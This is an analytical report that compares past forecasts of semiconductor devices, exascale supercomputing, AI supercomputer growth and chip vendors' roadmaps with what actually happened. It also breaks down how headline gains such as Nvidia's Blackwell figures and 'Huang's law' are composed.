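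A circuit's speed also depends on its wiring. The 2009 chapter describes a test circuit of nanowire transistors that ran at about 12 MHz because of the capacitance of the connecting wires. Theory predicted that the transistors themselves could switch at terahertz speeds, around 100,000 times as fast.

Engineers have also spent decades building design software and circuit libraries around CMOS. The 2011 ITRS chapter therefore estimated that even a specialised accelerator made from another device would have to perform about ten times better than its CMOS equivalent to be worth adopting. A different switch that still works by moving charge may not offer much improvement. A calculation cited in the chapter found that such a switch could be no smaller than a third of the gate length then planned for silicon in 2024, and that heat would limit how densely designers could pack these switches anyway.

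### Carbon nanotubes and graphene

A carbon nanotube is a cylinder of carbon atoms about 1 nm across. In a nanotube transistor, it replaces the silicon under the gate. Electrons travel along it almost without scattering, and the tube is so thin that even a very short gate can shut off the current. In one model in the 2009 ITRS chapter, nanotube transistors were 25 to 50 times as fast as 32 nm silicon in the ideal case, but only 2 to 10 times as fast in practical circuits.

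IBM made the best-known forecast, for carbon nanotube transistors. Weiss's *IBM Researchers Making Carbon Nanotube Production a Reality* reports that in 2012 IBM had placed about 10,000 nanotube devices on a square centimetre and hoped to have the basic manufacturing processes ready by 2017. A commercial chip needed about a billion devices. IBM later aimed for a working technology by 2020 because the ITRS had scheduled the 5 nm node for 2019, according to eeNews Europe's *IBM pledges nanotube transistor by 2020 or bust*. Wilfried Haensch, who led the project, expected silicon's progress to stall at that point and said that "there really is nothing else", according to Fierce Network.

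The roadmap committee was almost as hopeful. In 2011 it singled out carbon electronics as likely to be ready for manufacture in five to ten years, or between 2016 and 2021. ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices Summary* (2013) repeated the five-to-ten-year estimate, which moved the window to 2018–2023.

Nanotubes have made progress since then. In 2019 a team at MIT ran a program on a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. Chemistry World's *Post-silicon age dawns as carbon nanotube transistors made in chip factories* reports that US researchers then made the transistors in commercial silicon plants. But nanotube processors are still not a commercial product in 2026.

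The main difficulty with carbon nanotube transistors is yield. Some nanotubes are metallic and conduct all the time, so a transistor that contains one never fully switches off. The 2023 IRDS chapter sets a target of 99.9999% semiconducting tubes, packed at more than 125 per micrometre. At that density, a transistor 40 nm wide would hold five tubes, and a chip with ten billion transistors would hold 50 billion. Even at the target purity, 50,000 of them would be metallic. Designers would need circuits that tolerate these faults, or manufacturers would need a way to remove the metallic tubes.

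Silicon also never reached the point where IBM expected it to fail. Manufacturers sold "5 nm" silicon chips in 2020, but gates are still about 14 nm long. Nanotubes have their clearest advantage at gate lengths below 10 nm, which the industry has not needed.

The carbon forecast also covered graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Electrons move through it extremely fast, and manufacturers could pattern it with ordinary lithography. But graphene has no band gap, the range of forbidden energies that lets a semiconductor stop conducting. The transistors described in the 2009 chapter carried only about 2.5 to 7 times as much current when on as when off, while digital logic needs a ratio in the thousands. Cutting the sheet into ribbons less than 5 nm wide opens a gap, but rough edges then slow the electrons. The 2011 chapter called graphene transistors unsuitable for digital logic but still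 forecast that carbon electronics would be ready within a decade. By 2023 the IRDS had replaced graphene on its short list for extending CMOS with other atom-thin materials, such as molybdenum disulphide, which have a band gap but are also still in research.

### Tunnel transistors and spin devices

At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs a gate voltage change of at least 60 millivolts (mV) to cut its current tenfold as it switches off. Cutting the current by a factor of 10,000 therefore takes at least 240 mV, which limits how far designers can lower the supply voltage. In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through an energy barrier instead of over it, and the gate controls whether they can pass. In principle, a tunnel transistor needs less than 60 mV for each tenfold change in current.

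The 2011 committee wanted new ways to lower supply voltages between 2018 and 2026 and scored tunnel transistors between 16 and 17, but they remain laboratory devices. The most promising one in the 2023 IRDS chapter needs only 48 mV to increase its current tenfold, but it stays below 60 mV only up to 0.31 microamps per micrometre of width. Even low-power chips need at least 1 to 10, which is about 3 to 30 times more. Defects are a large part of the problem, because each one can give electrons another path through the barrier.

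Spin transistors would use the magnetic orientation of electrons, called spin, as well as their charge. The source and drain are magnets, and the current depends on whether the electrons' spins line up with the drain. In 2011 the committee noted that nobody had built a working one, and it gave no production date. By 2023 nobody had demonstrated full operation of either main design. Researchers had controlled spins with a gate only below 40 kelvin. In germanium devices at room temperature, the magnetic effect changed resistance by little more than 0.1%.

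Spin-based devices did much better in memory. A spin-transfer memory cell stores a bit as the direction of magnetisation in a thin layer, and a current of electrons with aligned spins reverses that direction. The 2011 committee expected this memory to be ready for manufacture within five to ten years, and Samsung began volume production of a version built into other chips in 2019. The memory's layers go on top of finished CMOS transistors and need only three or four extra masks, so manufacturers could add them to a process they already ran.

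### Memristors and other new memories

Memristor memory, also called resistive memory, stores a bit in a thin insulating film. A voltage changes the film's resistance by moving atoms within it, and the resistance stays the same when the power is off. In 2011 Hewlett-Packard, which had done much to publicise the device, planned to launch a replacement for flash memory with the chip maker Hynix in summer 2013, but the product never appeared. The ITRS committee wanted new memories to replace SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, and possibly flash by 2018.

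Resistive memory was ready for manufacture roughly when the committee had forecast, and it reached the market mainly as small blocks inside microcontrollers, but it did not replace SRAM or flash. Researchers also use arrays of resistive cells to multiply numbers where they are stored, which could save energy in neural networks. The IRDS chapter reports several demonstrations with trained networks, but says training on such arrays remains difficult because the cells' resistance changes unevenly.

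Intel and Micron came closest to creating a new kind of mass-market memory. In 2015 they announced 3D XPoint, promising a thousandth of the delay of flash, a thousand times its endurance and ten times the density of ordinary working memory. Intel sold it for several years under the name Optane, but began winding down the business in 2022. Meanwhile, flash kept improving because manufacturers stacked its cells in layers, reaching 96 layers by the time of the IRDS account. According to that account, there is little reason to risk an unproven replacement while the established product is still improving.

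### Changes that kept the silicon process

Forecasts of changes within CMOS have a better record, though far from perfect. High-k insulators replaced the gate's leaky insulating layer. Compound semiconductors combine elements such as indium, gallium and arsenic, and electrons move through them faster than through silicon. Backside power puts the power supply wires on the underside of the chip. The two ITRS forecasts from 2009 come from Allan.

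| Change | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-k insulator and metal gate | Intel in 2003: production in 2007 | 2007 | On time |
| Flash memory stacked in layers | ITRS in 2009: 2014 | 2013 | One year early |
| Fins | Intel in 2011: production that year | Chips on sale in 2012 | On time |
| Gate-all-around | ITRS in 2015: about 2019 | High volume in 2024 or 2025 | About five years late |
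| Compound-semiconductor channels | ITRS in 2009: about 2019 | Not in mainstream processors by 2026 | At least seven years late |
| Backside power | Intel in 2021: 2024 | 2025 | About one year late |

Compound semiconductors are the most informative failure. They were supposed to go into otherwise normal CMOS transistors, but their atoms are spaced differently from silicon's, so they tend to form defects when grown on a silicon wafer. Changes seem easier to forecast when they keep the silicon that carries the current and alter what surrounds it. The nanowire transistor, the top-rated device of 2011, also fits this pattern. Its gate wraps around a thin wire, and today's gate-all-around transistors apply the same idea to silicon sheets.

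The comparison somewhat favors forecasts within CMOS. Intel announced its fin transistors less than a year before production, when it already had working chips, while IBM was forecasting nanotube transistors six to eight years ahead. Companies also tend to announce a date once they have chosen a design and begun paying for it. Still, gate-all-around transistors did reach production after a delay, while nanotube transistors have yet to do so.

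More changes of this kind are coming. I-Connect007 (2023) reports that Intel combined stacked transistors (CFETs) with backside power in a research device.

### Does a new paradigm always arrive?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argues that the fate of any one device hardly matters. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how much computation $1,000 could buy from 1900 onwards, through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improved slowly at first, then quickly, and by the time it levelled off, another was taking over. On this view, a forecaster who fits a trend to one technology will miss the next. Kurzweil thought three-dimensional circuits made from nanotubes were the most likely successor to the flat silicon chip.

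His curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) extends the curve to 2023 by adding a $270 gaming card with 21.4 TFLOP/s. The essay's fitted curve has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 and implies roughly 1,000 times better price-performance by 2030, compared with about 10 times for an ordinary exponential.

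The estimate of a 1,000-fold gain is sensitive to the assumed doubling time and starting point. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years would give a gain of about 185 times over seven years. To reach 1,000 times, the doubling time would have to average 0.7 years, or the 2023 hardware would have to start below the curve and catch up. The essay's author called the fit eyeballed and the result rough, but wrote in the comments that they still expected a gain of at least 100 times.

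The data to 2026 are much closer to the ordinary exponential. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, which is a factor of 3.3 in three years. The essay's doubling time implied a factor of 9.4 even without further acceleration, so the hardware is already 1.5 doublings behind. If growth continues at 49%, the gain from 2023 to 2030 will be about 16 times. To reach 1,000 times by 2030, price-performance would now have to double about every six months.

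Older data also show progress slowing. In a comment on the essay, a former chip designer used published prices to calculate how long each hundredfold improvement took. The first took six years, from 1997 to 2003, the second nine years and the third eleven. The implied doubling time grew from 0.9 to 1.7 years, whereas on Kurzweil's curve it should have shrunk.

The essay's best defence is that price-performance can improve without better transistors, since prices can fall as production grows and vendors' margins shrink. This is true, although cutting margins helps only once. Kurzweil's argument is also partly right. When clock speeds stalled, parallel chips such as GPUs kept making computation cheaper, which someone extrapolating from single processors would have missed. But GPUs use the same silicon transistors as the processors before them. The pattern of the past century is a reason to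 assign some probability to a surprise, but it can't be used to predict when one will come, and none of the devices above is close to replacing silicon transistors.

### Optical, reversible and quantum computing

Optical computers use light instead of electric current to do arithmetic. In 2014 the British start-up Optalysys forecast an optical machine with the equivalent of 17 × 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. No such machine appeared, and the company later turned to encryption hardware. Lightmatter, an American start-up, planned to launch an optical AI processor in 2021, but its main products now use light to carry data between conventional chips.

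Reversible computing aims to avoid the heat that a circuit must release whenever it erases a bit, which is at least 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Another commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* said that random noise raises the practical minimum to more than 100 times the thermal energy kT, or about 4 × 10^-19 joules. Reversible circuits recover energy instead of discarding it, but they need more operations or more space. The start-up Vaire Computing has aimed to release a chip for running AI models in 2027, so its forecast is not yet due. According to the IRDS chapter, experimental arrays that recycle their charge have done more than a trillion multiply-and-add operations per second per milliwatt, not counting the energy needed to convert the results to digital form.

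Quantum computer makers have met some of their target dates, but those targets were not for cheaper general computing. In 2020 IBM planned a processor with 1,121 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, for 2023, and it delivered one in December 2023. Its next major target is a machine with 200 error-corrected qubits in 2029. That machine would suit specialized problems such as simulating molecules, but it would not replace the GPUs that do the ordinary arithmetic for training AI models.

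## Why was the first exascale supercomputer late?

An exascale supercomputer sustains 10^18 FLOP/s. The trend in supercomputer speed pointed to the first one arriving in 2018, but Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached exascale only in 2022. The delay was mainly due to power consumption. An exascale machine built with the chips available in 2018 would have drawn about 67 MW, but the US government wanted one that drew 20 MW.

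### The line that pointed to 2018

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest computers every June and November since 1993. Owners submit results from High-Performance Linpack, a test of how fast a machine solves a huge system of linear equations at 64-bit precision. Solving N equations takes about (2/3)N³ operations on N² numbers, so the machine can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Linpack therefore mainly tests arithmetic speed, and a machine with slow memory can still score well.

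The speed of the fastest supercomputer rose along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot. It reached 10^12 FLOP/s in 1997 and 10^15 in 2008, with Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That is a doubling every 1.1 years, and the same pace would lead to 10^18 in 2019. A chart by Intel's Shekhar Borkar in *Exascale Computing* (Borkar, 2013) shows thousandfold gains taking 12, 11 and then 10 years, which would put 10^18 in 2018, ten years after Roadrunner.

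Jeff Nichols, who led computing at Oak Ridge, told the trade publication The Next Platform that the original goal was 10^18 operations per second in 2018, mostly for the poetry of it. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* lists delivery in 2018 as a design constraint, along with a price under $200 million and power under 20 MW.

In 2007 DARPA, the US defence research agency, commissioned a study of how computers might become a thousand times more capable by 2015. Reaching exascale by then, seven years after Roadrunner, would have required performance to double every 8.4 months, which was too fast for the date to have come from extending the trend. According to the foreword of the resulting 2008 report (reprinted in Richards and Campbell, 2010, *Extreme Scale Computing Studies*), the group was assessing the state of the art, not proposing a machine or a roadmap.

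Frontier's first official result, in May 2022, was 1.102 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, put this seven years behind DARPA's goal and four years behind the extrapolated curve. The curve on their plot bends in 2013. From Roadrunner to Frontier, the record doubled every 1.4 years on average.

According to The Next Platform's *At Long Last, HPC Officially Breaks The Exascale Barrier*, performance fell below the trend in 2016. The article attributes this to the end of Dennard scaling, which had let chips run faster without running hotter, and to the later slowdown in Moore's law. It also reports rumours that two Chinese machines had already passed 10^18 operations per second. Their owners never submitted results, so the first confirmed exascale machine dates from 2022.

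### Which design needed 67 MW?

Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame led DARPA's study group of 22 experts. They were looking for a thousandfold gain in arithmetic, memory and bandwidth from a machine that would fit in 500 racks and draw at most 20 MW.

*Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, shows how tight the power limit was. At 10^18 operations per second, each picojoule (10^-12 joules) per operation adds 1 MW. A 20 MW limit therefore allowed only 20 picojoules per operation, including the energy to move the data. Fetching one 64-bit number from memory for every operation would have taken 1.3 GW with the technology of the time.

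| Machine | Power at 10^18 FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Existing technology, scaled up | Over 600 MW |
| "Stripped down" system on projected 2015 technology | Over 150 MW |
| Clean-sheet design for 2015 | 67 MW |
| Summit (2018), scaled up | About 67 MW |
| Frontier (2022) | 19 MW |

The two highest figures come from Al Geist, chief technology officer of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF). His 150 MW figure and the 67 MW in the row below almost certainly describe different designs, although both assume projected 2015 technology.

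*Exascale Computing* (Kogge, 2009), by the study's leader, describes three designs. The "heavyweight" design used descendants of ordinary microprocessors. The "lightweight" one used small custom processors, with only a compute chip and some memory at each node. The third, designed from scratch, needed 67 MW. Geist's "stripped down" system sounds like the lightweight design. Kogge also told OLCF that the group's best forecast for 2015 was "over three times the goal", which fits 67 MW but not 150 MW.

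Other power estimates also depended heavily on the choice of processor. Berkeley Lab calculated that a climate-modeling machine with about a fifth of exascale speed would need 20 MW if based on IBM's low-power Blue Gene computers, but 179 MW if based on AMD's processors.

The clean-sheet design had about 224,000 identical chips in 583 cabinets. Each chip had 742 simple cores, and each core had four arithmetic units running at 1.5 GHz. Multiplying the number of chips, cores per chip, units per core and clock speed gives a peak speed of 10^18 operations per second, so the design would have fallen somewhat short of exascale on Linpack.

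The experts' forecasts were more accurate than either official date. In 2009 Kogge thought the two evolutionary designs would reach exascale in "at best 2020ish", with limited memory. In 2013 JASON thought a 20 MW machine with a peak of 10^18 operations per second was likely within six to ten years, between 2019 and 2023, but warned that it would be short of memory and bandwidth. Frontier arrived within JASON's window and had the shortages JASON predicted.

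### Waiting for efficiency

Oak Ridge's previous machine, Summit, drew 9.8 MW and delivered 14.7 GFLOP/s per watt, compared with 14.9 for the clean-sheet design. Kogge and Dally calculate that a machine 6.7 times the size of Summit would have sustained about 10^18 FLOP/s at about 67 MW. An exascale machine was therefore roughly feasible in 2018 for anyone willing to pay for it, though a network of that size might have caused other problems.

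*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts Summit's cost at about $200 million in 2025 dollars, so a version with 6.7 times as much hardware would have cost about $1.3 billion. Electricity would have added $67 million a year, based on Geist's estimate of about $1 million per megawatt each year. Frontier's contract came to $600 million, including $100 million for engineering. That was less than half the price of the enlarged Summit but three times the $200 million that planners had once allowed.

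The government also had little reason to rush. JASON found no national security need for exascale by 2020 and advised the Department of Energy to work on memory, bandwidth and energy use instead of aiming for a date. The department spent more than $300 million over eight years on research at six companies, with a power target of 20 MW.

Frontier reached 52.2 GFLOP/s per watt, 3.6 times Summit's efficiency. According to The Next Platform, it beat the power goal because it came four years later than planned. Meeting the power limit conflicted with meeting the original date, and the Department of Energy chose to delay the machine.

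### What the 2008 report got right and wrong

The report named four obstacles: power, moving data, hardware faults, and the need to run about a billion operations at once. It concluded, correctly, that trends at the time were insufficient to reach exascale. According to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*, that conclusion covered the next five to ten years, which means until 2018 at the latest.

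Kogge and Dally, who both worked on the report, also credit it with predicting flat clock speeds, large numbers of simple cores, and memory chips stacked close to the processor. The 1.5 GHz clock in its clean-sheet design looks especially accurate compared with the 2007 ITRS, which projected that fast processors would run at 9.2 GHz by 2016. The group was also right that moving data would use more energy than arithmetic.

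The biggest technical development it missed was the mixed machine, in which ordinary processors manage the work and GPUs do most of the arithmetic. Roadrunner had already paired two kinds of processor in 2008. Frontier has 9,408 nodes, each with one ordinary processor and four GPUs, while the clean-sheet design had 224,000. Having fewer nodes saves power because they need fewer network connections. It also makes the parallelism easier to handle, because programmers can divide a problem among about 38,000 GPUs and leave each GPU to run thousands of operations at once.

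The group was also too pessimistic about faults. Supercomputers protect long calculations by saving regular copies of their state, called checkpoints, and restarting from the last one after a failure. Geist recalls predictions that an exascale machine might fail before it could finish saving a checkpoint. A companion study to the 2008 report called checkpointing a "non-starter" at this scale. Frontier can still use it because flash memory in each node cut the time for a checkpoint from minutes to seconds, and chip makers built processors that tolerate more errors.

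Geist concluded that exascale had needed only "very incremental steps", with no exotic technology. This is fair criticism of the report's call for new architectures, but it doesn't show that the warning was unnecessary. Some of those steps came from research that the government funded because of such warnings, and others came from outside supercomputing. The 2008 group did not foresee machine learning, which created a large market for the GPUs that Frontier's designers needed.

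### A thousand times the speed, but not the memory

Frontier was more than 1,000 times as fast as Roadrunner on Linpack. Kogge and Dally report that over the same period, the leading machines' memory capacity per FLOP/s fell by a factor of more than 10, and their memory bandwidth per FLOP/s by a factor of more than 3. So memory capacity grew less than about 110-fold, and bandwidth less than about 360-fold. Kogge and Dally conclude that Frontier met the exascale goals for problems dominated by arithmetic, but not for those that depend on memory or bandwidth.

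The cost of memory was one reason. Machines once had about one byte of memory for each FLOP/s. JASON calculated that enough memory to keep this ratio at exascale would cost $5 billion at 2013 prices and about $1 billion in 2020, when a whole machine typically cost $100–200 million. The official target was 50 petabytes, about 170 times the memory of existing petascale machines. Planners had therefore given up on a thousandfold increase in memory years before Frontier.

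A second test, HPCG, shows the effect on speed. It also solves linear equations, but nearly all the matrix entries are zero, as in many physics simulations. The machine uses each number only a few times before it needs another from memory, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The HPCG results come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), and most of the Linpack results come from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026).

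| Machine | Linpack (10^15 FLOP/s) | HPCG (10^15 FLOP/s) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

Fugaku, which led the TOP500 from 2020 to 2022, has a third of Frontier's Linpack speed but still beats it on HPCG, a benchmark based on sparse problems. A scientist with such a problem might have gained nothing from the move to exascale.

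Summit's 27,648 GPUs had a combined peak of about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so by peak 16-bit speed a machine passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2018, exactly when the trend implied. A forecast of "10^18 FLOP/s in 2018" was therefore on time for 16-bit peak speed, four years too early for Linpack, and is still far from true for HPCG. Users of such a forecast need to know which measure best resembles their own workload. AI training consists largely of dense matrix multiplication at low precision, so HPCG is too pessimistic a guide to it, although memory bandwidth limits AI chips too.

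### The record in 2026 and the zettascale forecasts

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026 and kept it in November. LineShine and the next four machines, El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and Germany's JUPITER Booster, are the only ones on the list above 10^18 FLOP/s.

The record has therefore only doubled since Frontier's debut four years earlier. If the pace of 1997–2008 had continued, the leader would now run at about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, five doublings above LineShine. Efficiency gains have contributed little. TOP500 lists LineShine at 42.2 MW and 52.07 GFLOP/s per watt, making it no more efficient than Frontier was in 2022. El Capitan is more efficient, at 60.94 GFLOP/s per watt.

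LineShine is also a poor indicator of China's position in AI. Its speed rises only 3.6 times on a test that allows lower precision, because it has no chips designed for low-precision work. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the result had more to do with Beijing's wish to show it can build such systems from its own chips.

Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November TOP500 list were new, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres buying up the hardware. *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (Xinhua, 2026) counts 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones on the list, but submission is voluntary and some Chinese centres have kept their machines off it.

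The next thousandfold step is zettascale, or 10^21 FLOP/s. A Workshop on the Frontiers of Extreme Computing considered it in 2005, three years before Roadrunner. If the 14-year gap between Roadrunner and Frontier were repeated, the first zettascale machine would arrive in 2036. At the pace since 2022, one doubling in four years, it would arrive around 2061.

Kogge and Dally consider a zettascale Linpack machine infeasible in 2036. They expect the energy of a 64-bit operation to fall from about 10 picojoules to 2 or 3, but at 10^21 operations per second the arithmetic alone would still draw 2–3 GW. The wires on a chip are unlikely to get much closer together, and stacking circuits saves little energy. They think a thousandfold gain on particular scientific problems is more plausible, through specialised chips, lower precision and AI methods that replace part of the simulation. One bioinformatics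 accelerator has already achieved a 15,000-fold gain.

### AI supercomputers grew by spending more

Companies building machines for AI did not accept limits like 20 MW or $200 million. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to those that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating. Their speed at 16-bit precision grew 2.5 times a year, doubling about every nine months. More chips and faster chips each contributed a factor of 1.6 a year.

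Pilz and colleagues contrast this with growth of 1.45 times a year for the fastest machine on the TOP500, a figure they take from earlier work. That looks too low, since the record rose from 10^12 in 1997 to 1.1 × 10^18 in 2022, or 1.74 times a year. AI machines still grew considerably faster than that.

Most of the difference comes from higher spending. The speed of the leading AI machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, their cost by 1.9 and their power use by 2.0. Speed per dollar therefore rose only about 32% a year, so with flat budgets speed would have doubled every two and a half years instead of every nine months. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in speed.

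The largest machine in the data, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 MW. El Capitan, the fastest public machine at the time, had 22% of Colossus's 16-bit speed. These estimates are rough. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the cost estimate for any one machine could be off by a factor of three.

Extending the trends to June 2030 gives a machine with 2 million chips that would cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Its speed would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, 20 times the zettascale figure that Kogge and Dally ruled out for 2036. The two forecasts are compatible because the first is for peak speed at 16 bits and the second is for measured speed at 64 bits.

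Pilz and colleagues think that companies could probably find the chips and the money, but doubt that they could find enough power. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses, so companies might have to spread a training run over several locations. Money would become a limit soon afterwards, because three more years of the same growth would raise the price of a single machine to about $1.4 trillion. Extending the trend in AI supercomputer speed is therefore largely a way of forecasting budgets, and anyone who treats it as a forecast of hardware progress will expect computing to get cheaper much faster than it has.

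## How reliable are chip vendors' own roadmaps?

Companies that build AI data centres plan mostly around chip vendors' roadmaps, which look one to five years ahead, much less far than the ITRS did. Vendors have usually delivered new products within a year of the promised date and at about the promised peak speed. They have been far less dependable about new manufacturing processes, and they seldom announce prices in advance.

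### Promises and outcomes

A vendor can call a chip launched when it announces the design, when the first customer receives one, or when factories produce it in volume. These dates can be a year or more apart, so the table lists the dates of first shipment and volume production separately where they differ.

| Promise | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, early 2010s: 10 nm process in 2015 | One minor laptop chip in 2018, volume in 2019 | About four years late |
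| Intel, July 2021: five nodes in four years | Three new processes in products by January 2026 | Two nodes short, half a year over |
| AMD, 2014: laptop chips 25 times as efficient by 2020 | 31.7 times | Beaten |
| AMD, 2021: data-centre chips 30 times as efficient by 2025 | 38 times | Beaten |
| Nvidia, March 2022: Hopper in the third quarter of 2022 | First systems in October 2022, volume in 2023 | About on time |
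| Nvidia, March 2024: Blackwell later in 2024 | First shipments in late 2024, volume in early 2025 | Volume about a quarter late |
| Nvidia, March 2025: Blackwell Ultra in the second half of 2025 | First systems in July 2025, volume that autumn | On time |
| Nvidia, June 2024: Rubin in 2026 | First shipments and volume in autumn 2026 | On time |
| Nvidia, March 2025: Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027 | Not yet due | Design reportedly cut back |
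| Nvidia, March 2025: Feynman in 2028 | Not yet due | |

Intel's 10 nm process was late because too few of the chips worked. The company wanted to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, and without EUV it had to print some layers in four or more passes. In 2015 Intel moved the date to 2017, and in 2018 it moved volume production to 2019.

Intel meant its "five nodes in four years" plan to make up the lost ground. RCR Wireless News' *Research note* lists the nodes as Intel 7, Intel 4, Intel 3, 20A and 18A. Intel 7 was an improved version of the 10 nm process under a new name. Intel cancelled 20A in 2024 before selling any chips made on it, but maintained that the plan was on track, according to TechSpot. A spokesperson said in RCR Wireless News' *Checking in on the Intel five nodes in four years plan* that Intel had always seen 20A as a "bridge" to 18A. Engineers may have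 used it that way, but nobody could buy a 20A processor, and Intel had to get the chips it had planned for 20A from an outside manufacturer.

Whether 18A was late depends on the milestone. Risk production, the first low-volume runs, began in spring 2025, within the four years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Foundry Roadmap Update*. Intel planned to start high-volume production by the end of 2025 and sell Panther Lake laptops broadly in January 2026, according to McKay's *Intel unveils Panther Lake, first Core Ultra on 18A Process*. According to TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake on Intel 18A*, the product shipped on schedule, but Intel no longer presents 18A as a process for outside customers. Intel 4 and Intel 3 also had only limited roll-outs, according to PC Gamer. Even so, three new processes in four and a half years is a great improvement on Intel's record with 10 nm.

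AMD beat both of its efficiency goals, partly because of what it chose to measure. The 25-fold goal covered laptop chips in typical use, when the processor is idle most of the time. By 2020 AMD's chips were five times as fast on its benchmarks and used about a sixth of the energy. Much of the saving came from using less power while idle, which does little for a data-centre chip that runs at full load all day. The 30-fold goal was more relevant to AI, since it rated a server with four accelerators on matrix arithmetic. It required operations per joule to double every year, but AMD promised nothing about operations per dollar.

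Nvidia has the best record of meeting its roadmap dates, partly because it designs chips for TSMC processes that are already in production and so doesn't have to predict when a new process will work. Its target dates are also broad, since a chip planned for "2026" is on time if it ships at any point that year. Blackwell's small delay came from a manufacturing fault that Nvidia fixed by changing one of the chip's masks.

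Nvidia's wording still has to be read carefully. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that the Vera Rubin platform was in "full production". Lee (2026) reports in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* that in late August suppliers in Taiwan were still looking for other work to sustain them until volume production. A buyer who expected large numbers of machines soon after January's announcement would have been more than half a year too early.

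### What goes into a headline gain

When Nvidia announced Blackwell's B200 in 2024, it advertised 20,000 TFLOP/s, five times the figure for Hopper's H100. The comparison used 4-bit arithmetic for the new chip and 8-bit for the old one. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the change of format accounted for a factor of two.

Both figures also depend on sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip some multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, which doubles the peak speed. Many neural networks don't fit this pattern and run at half the advertised rate. Sparsity doubles the figures for both the H100 and the B200, so it doesn't affect the ratio between them, but it inflates the speedup over a chip that lacks the feature, such as the P100 of 2016.

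The table breaks down both comparisons. The P100 has 610 mm² of silicon and the H100 has 814 mm², while the B200 joins two dies of about 800 mm² each in one package.

| Source of the gain | H100 to B200 | P100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised gain | 5.1× | 1,053× |
| Fewer bits per number | 2× | 4× |
| Sparsity | 1× | 2× |
| More silicon per package | 2.0× | 2.6× |
| Gain per mm², same precision | 1.3× | 50× |
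| *Increase in power, for comparison* | *1.7×* | *4×* |

The advertised gain is the product of the first four factors. Power is not counted separately because most of the extra power goes to the extra silicon. The H100 draws up to 700 W and the fastest version of the B200 draws 1,200 W, but power per square millimetre fell slightly. Leaving aside precision and sparsity, the B200 does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per watt.

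At the same numerical precision, speed per unit of chip area therefore rose by about 30% from Hopper to Blackwell, roughly the same as the increase in transistors per square millimetre. The rest of the fivefold gain came from using fewer bits per number and adding a second die. A user who stays at 8 bits gets 2.5 times the speed but has to pay for twice the silicon.

Part of the 50-fold gain since the P100 can't happen again. Transistor density rose about fivefold, and most of the remaining factor of ten came from Tensor Cores, circuits that Nvidia added in 2017 to multiply small matrices in a single step. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, credit Tensor Cores and hardware for 16-bit numbers with raising 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

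Designers can also speed up one number format at the expense of another. Blackwell Ultra's B300 reaches 14,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits and 4,500 at 8 bits, a ratio of 3.1 instead of the usual two. Nvidia cut back its 64-bit circuits so far that AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast at that precision. The same roadmap could therefore show faster chips for AI companies but slower ones for physicists who need 64-bit precision.

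### Huang's law

Huang's law is the claim that the AI performance of Nvidia's GPUs more than doubles every year, usually stated as a thousandfold gain in eight years. In 2024, Huang compared the P100, with 19 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, to the B200, with 20,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits with sparsity. That is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling time of 0.8 years.

In January 2026, Del Sozzo and colleagues compared this with the trend across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, holding the precision fixed. Speed at 16 bits grew by 62% a year, or by 73% if the speedup from sparsity is counted for the later chips. They concluded that mixing precisions, as Huang's law does, nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

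Mixing precisions accounts for a little over half of that difference. Dividing the gain between Huang's two chips by four, to undo the change from 16 bits to 4, leaves a 263-fold gain over eight years, or 101% a year. The remaining gap between 101% and 73% comes from the choice of chips and years. Huang's comparison starts just before Tensor Cores arrived and includes only flagship chips, which improved somewhat faster than the full range.

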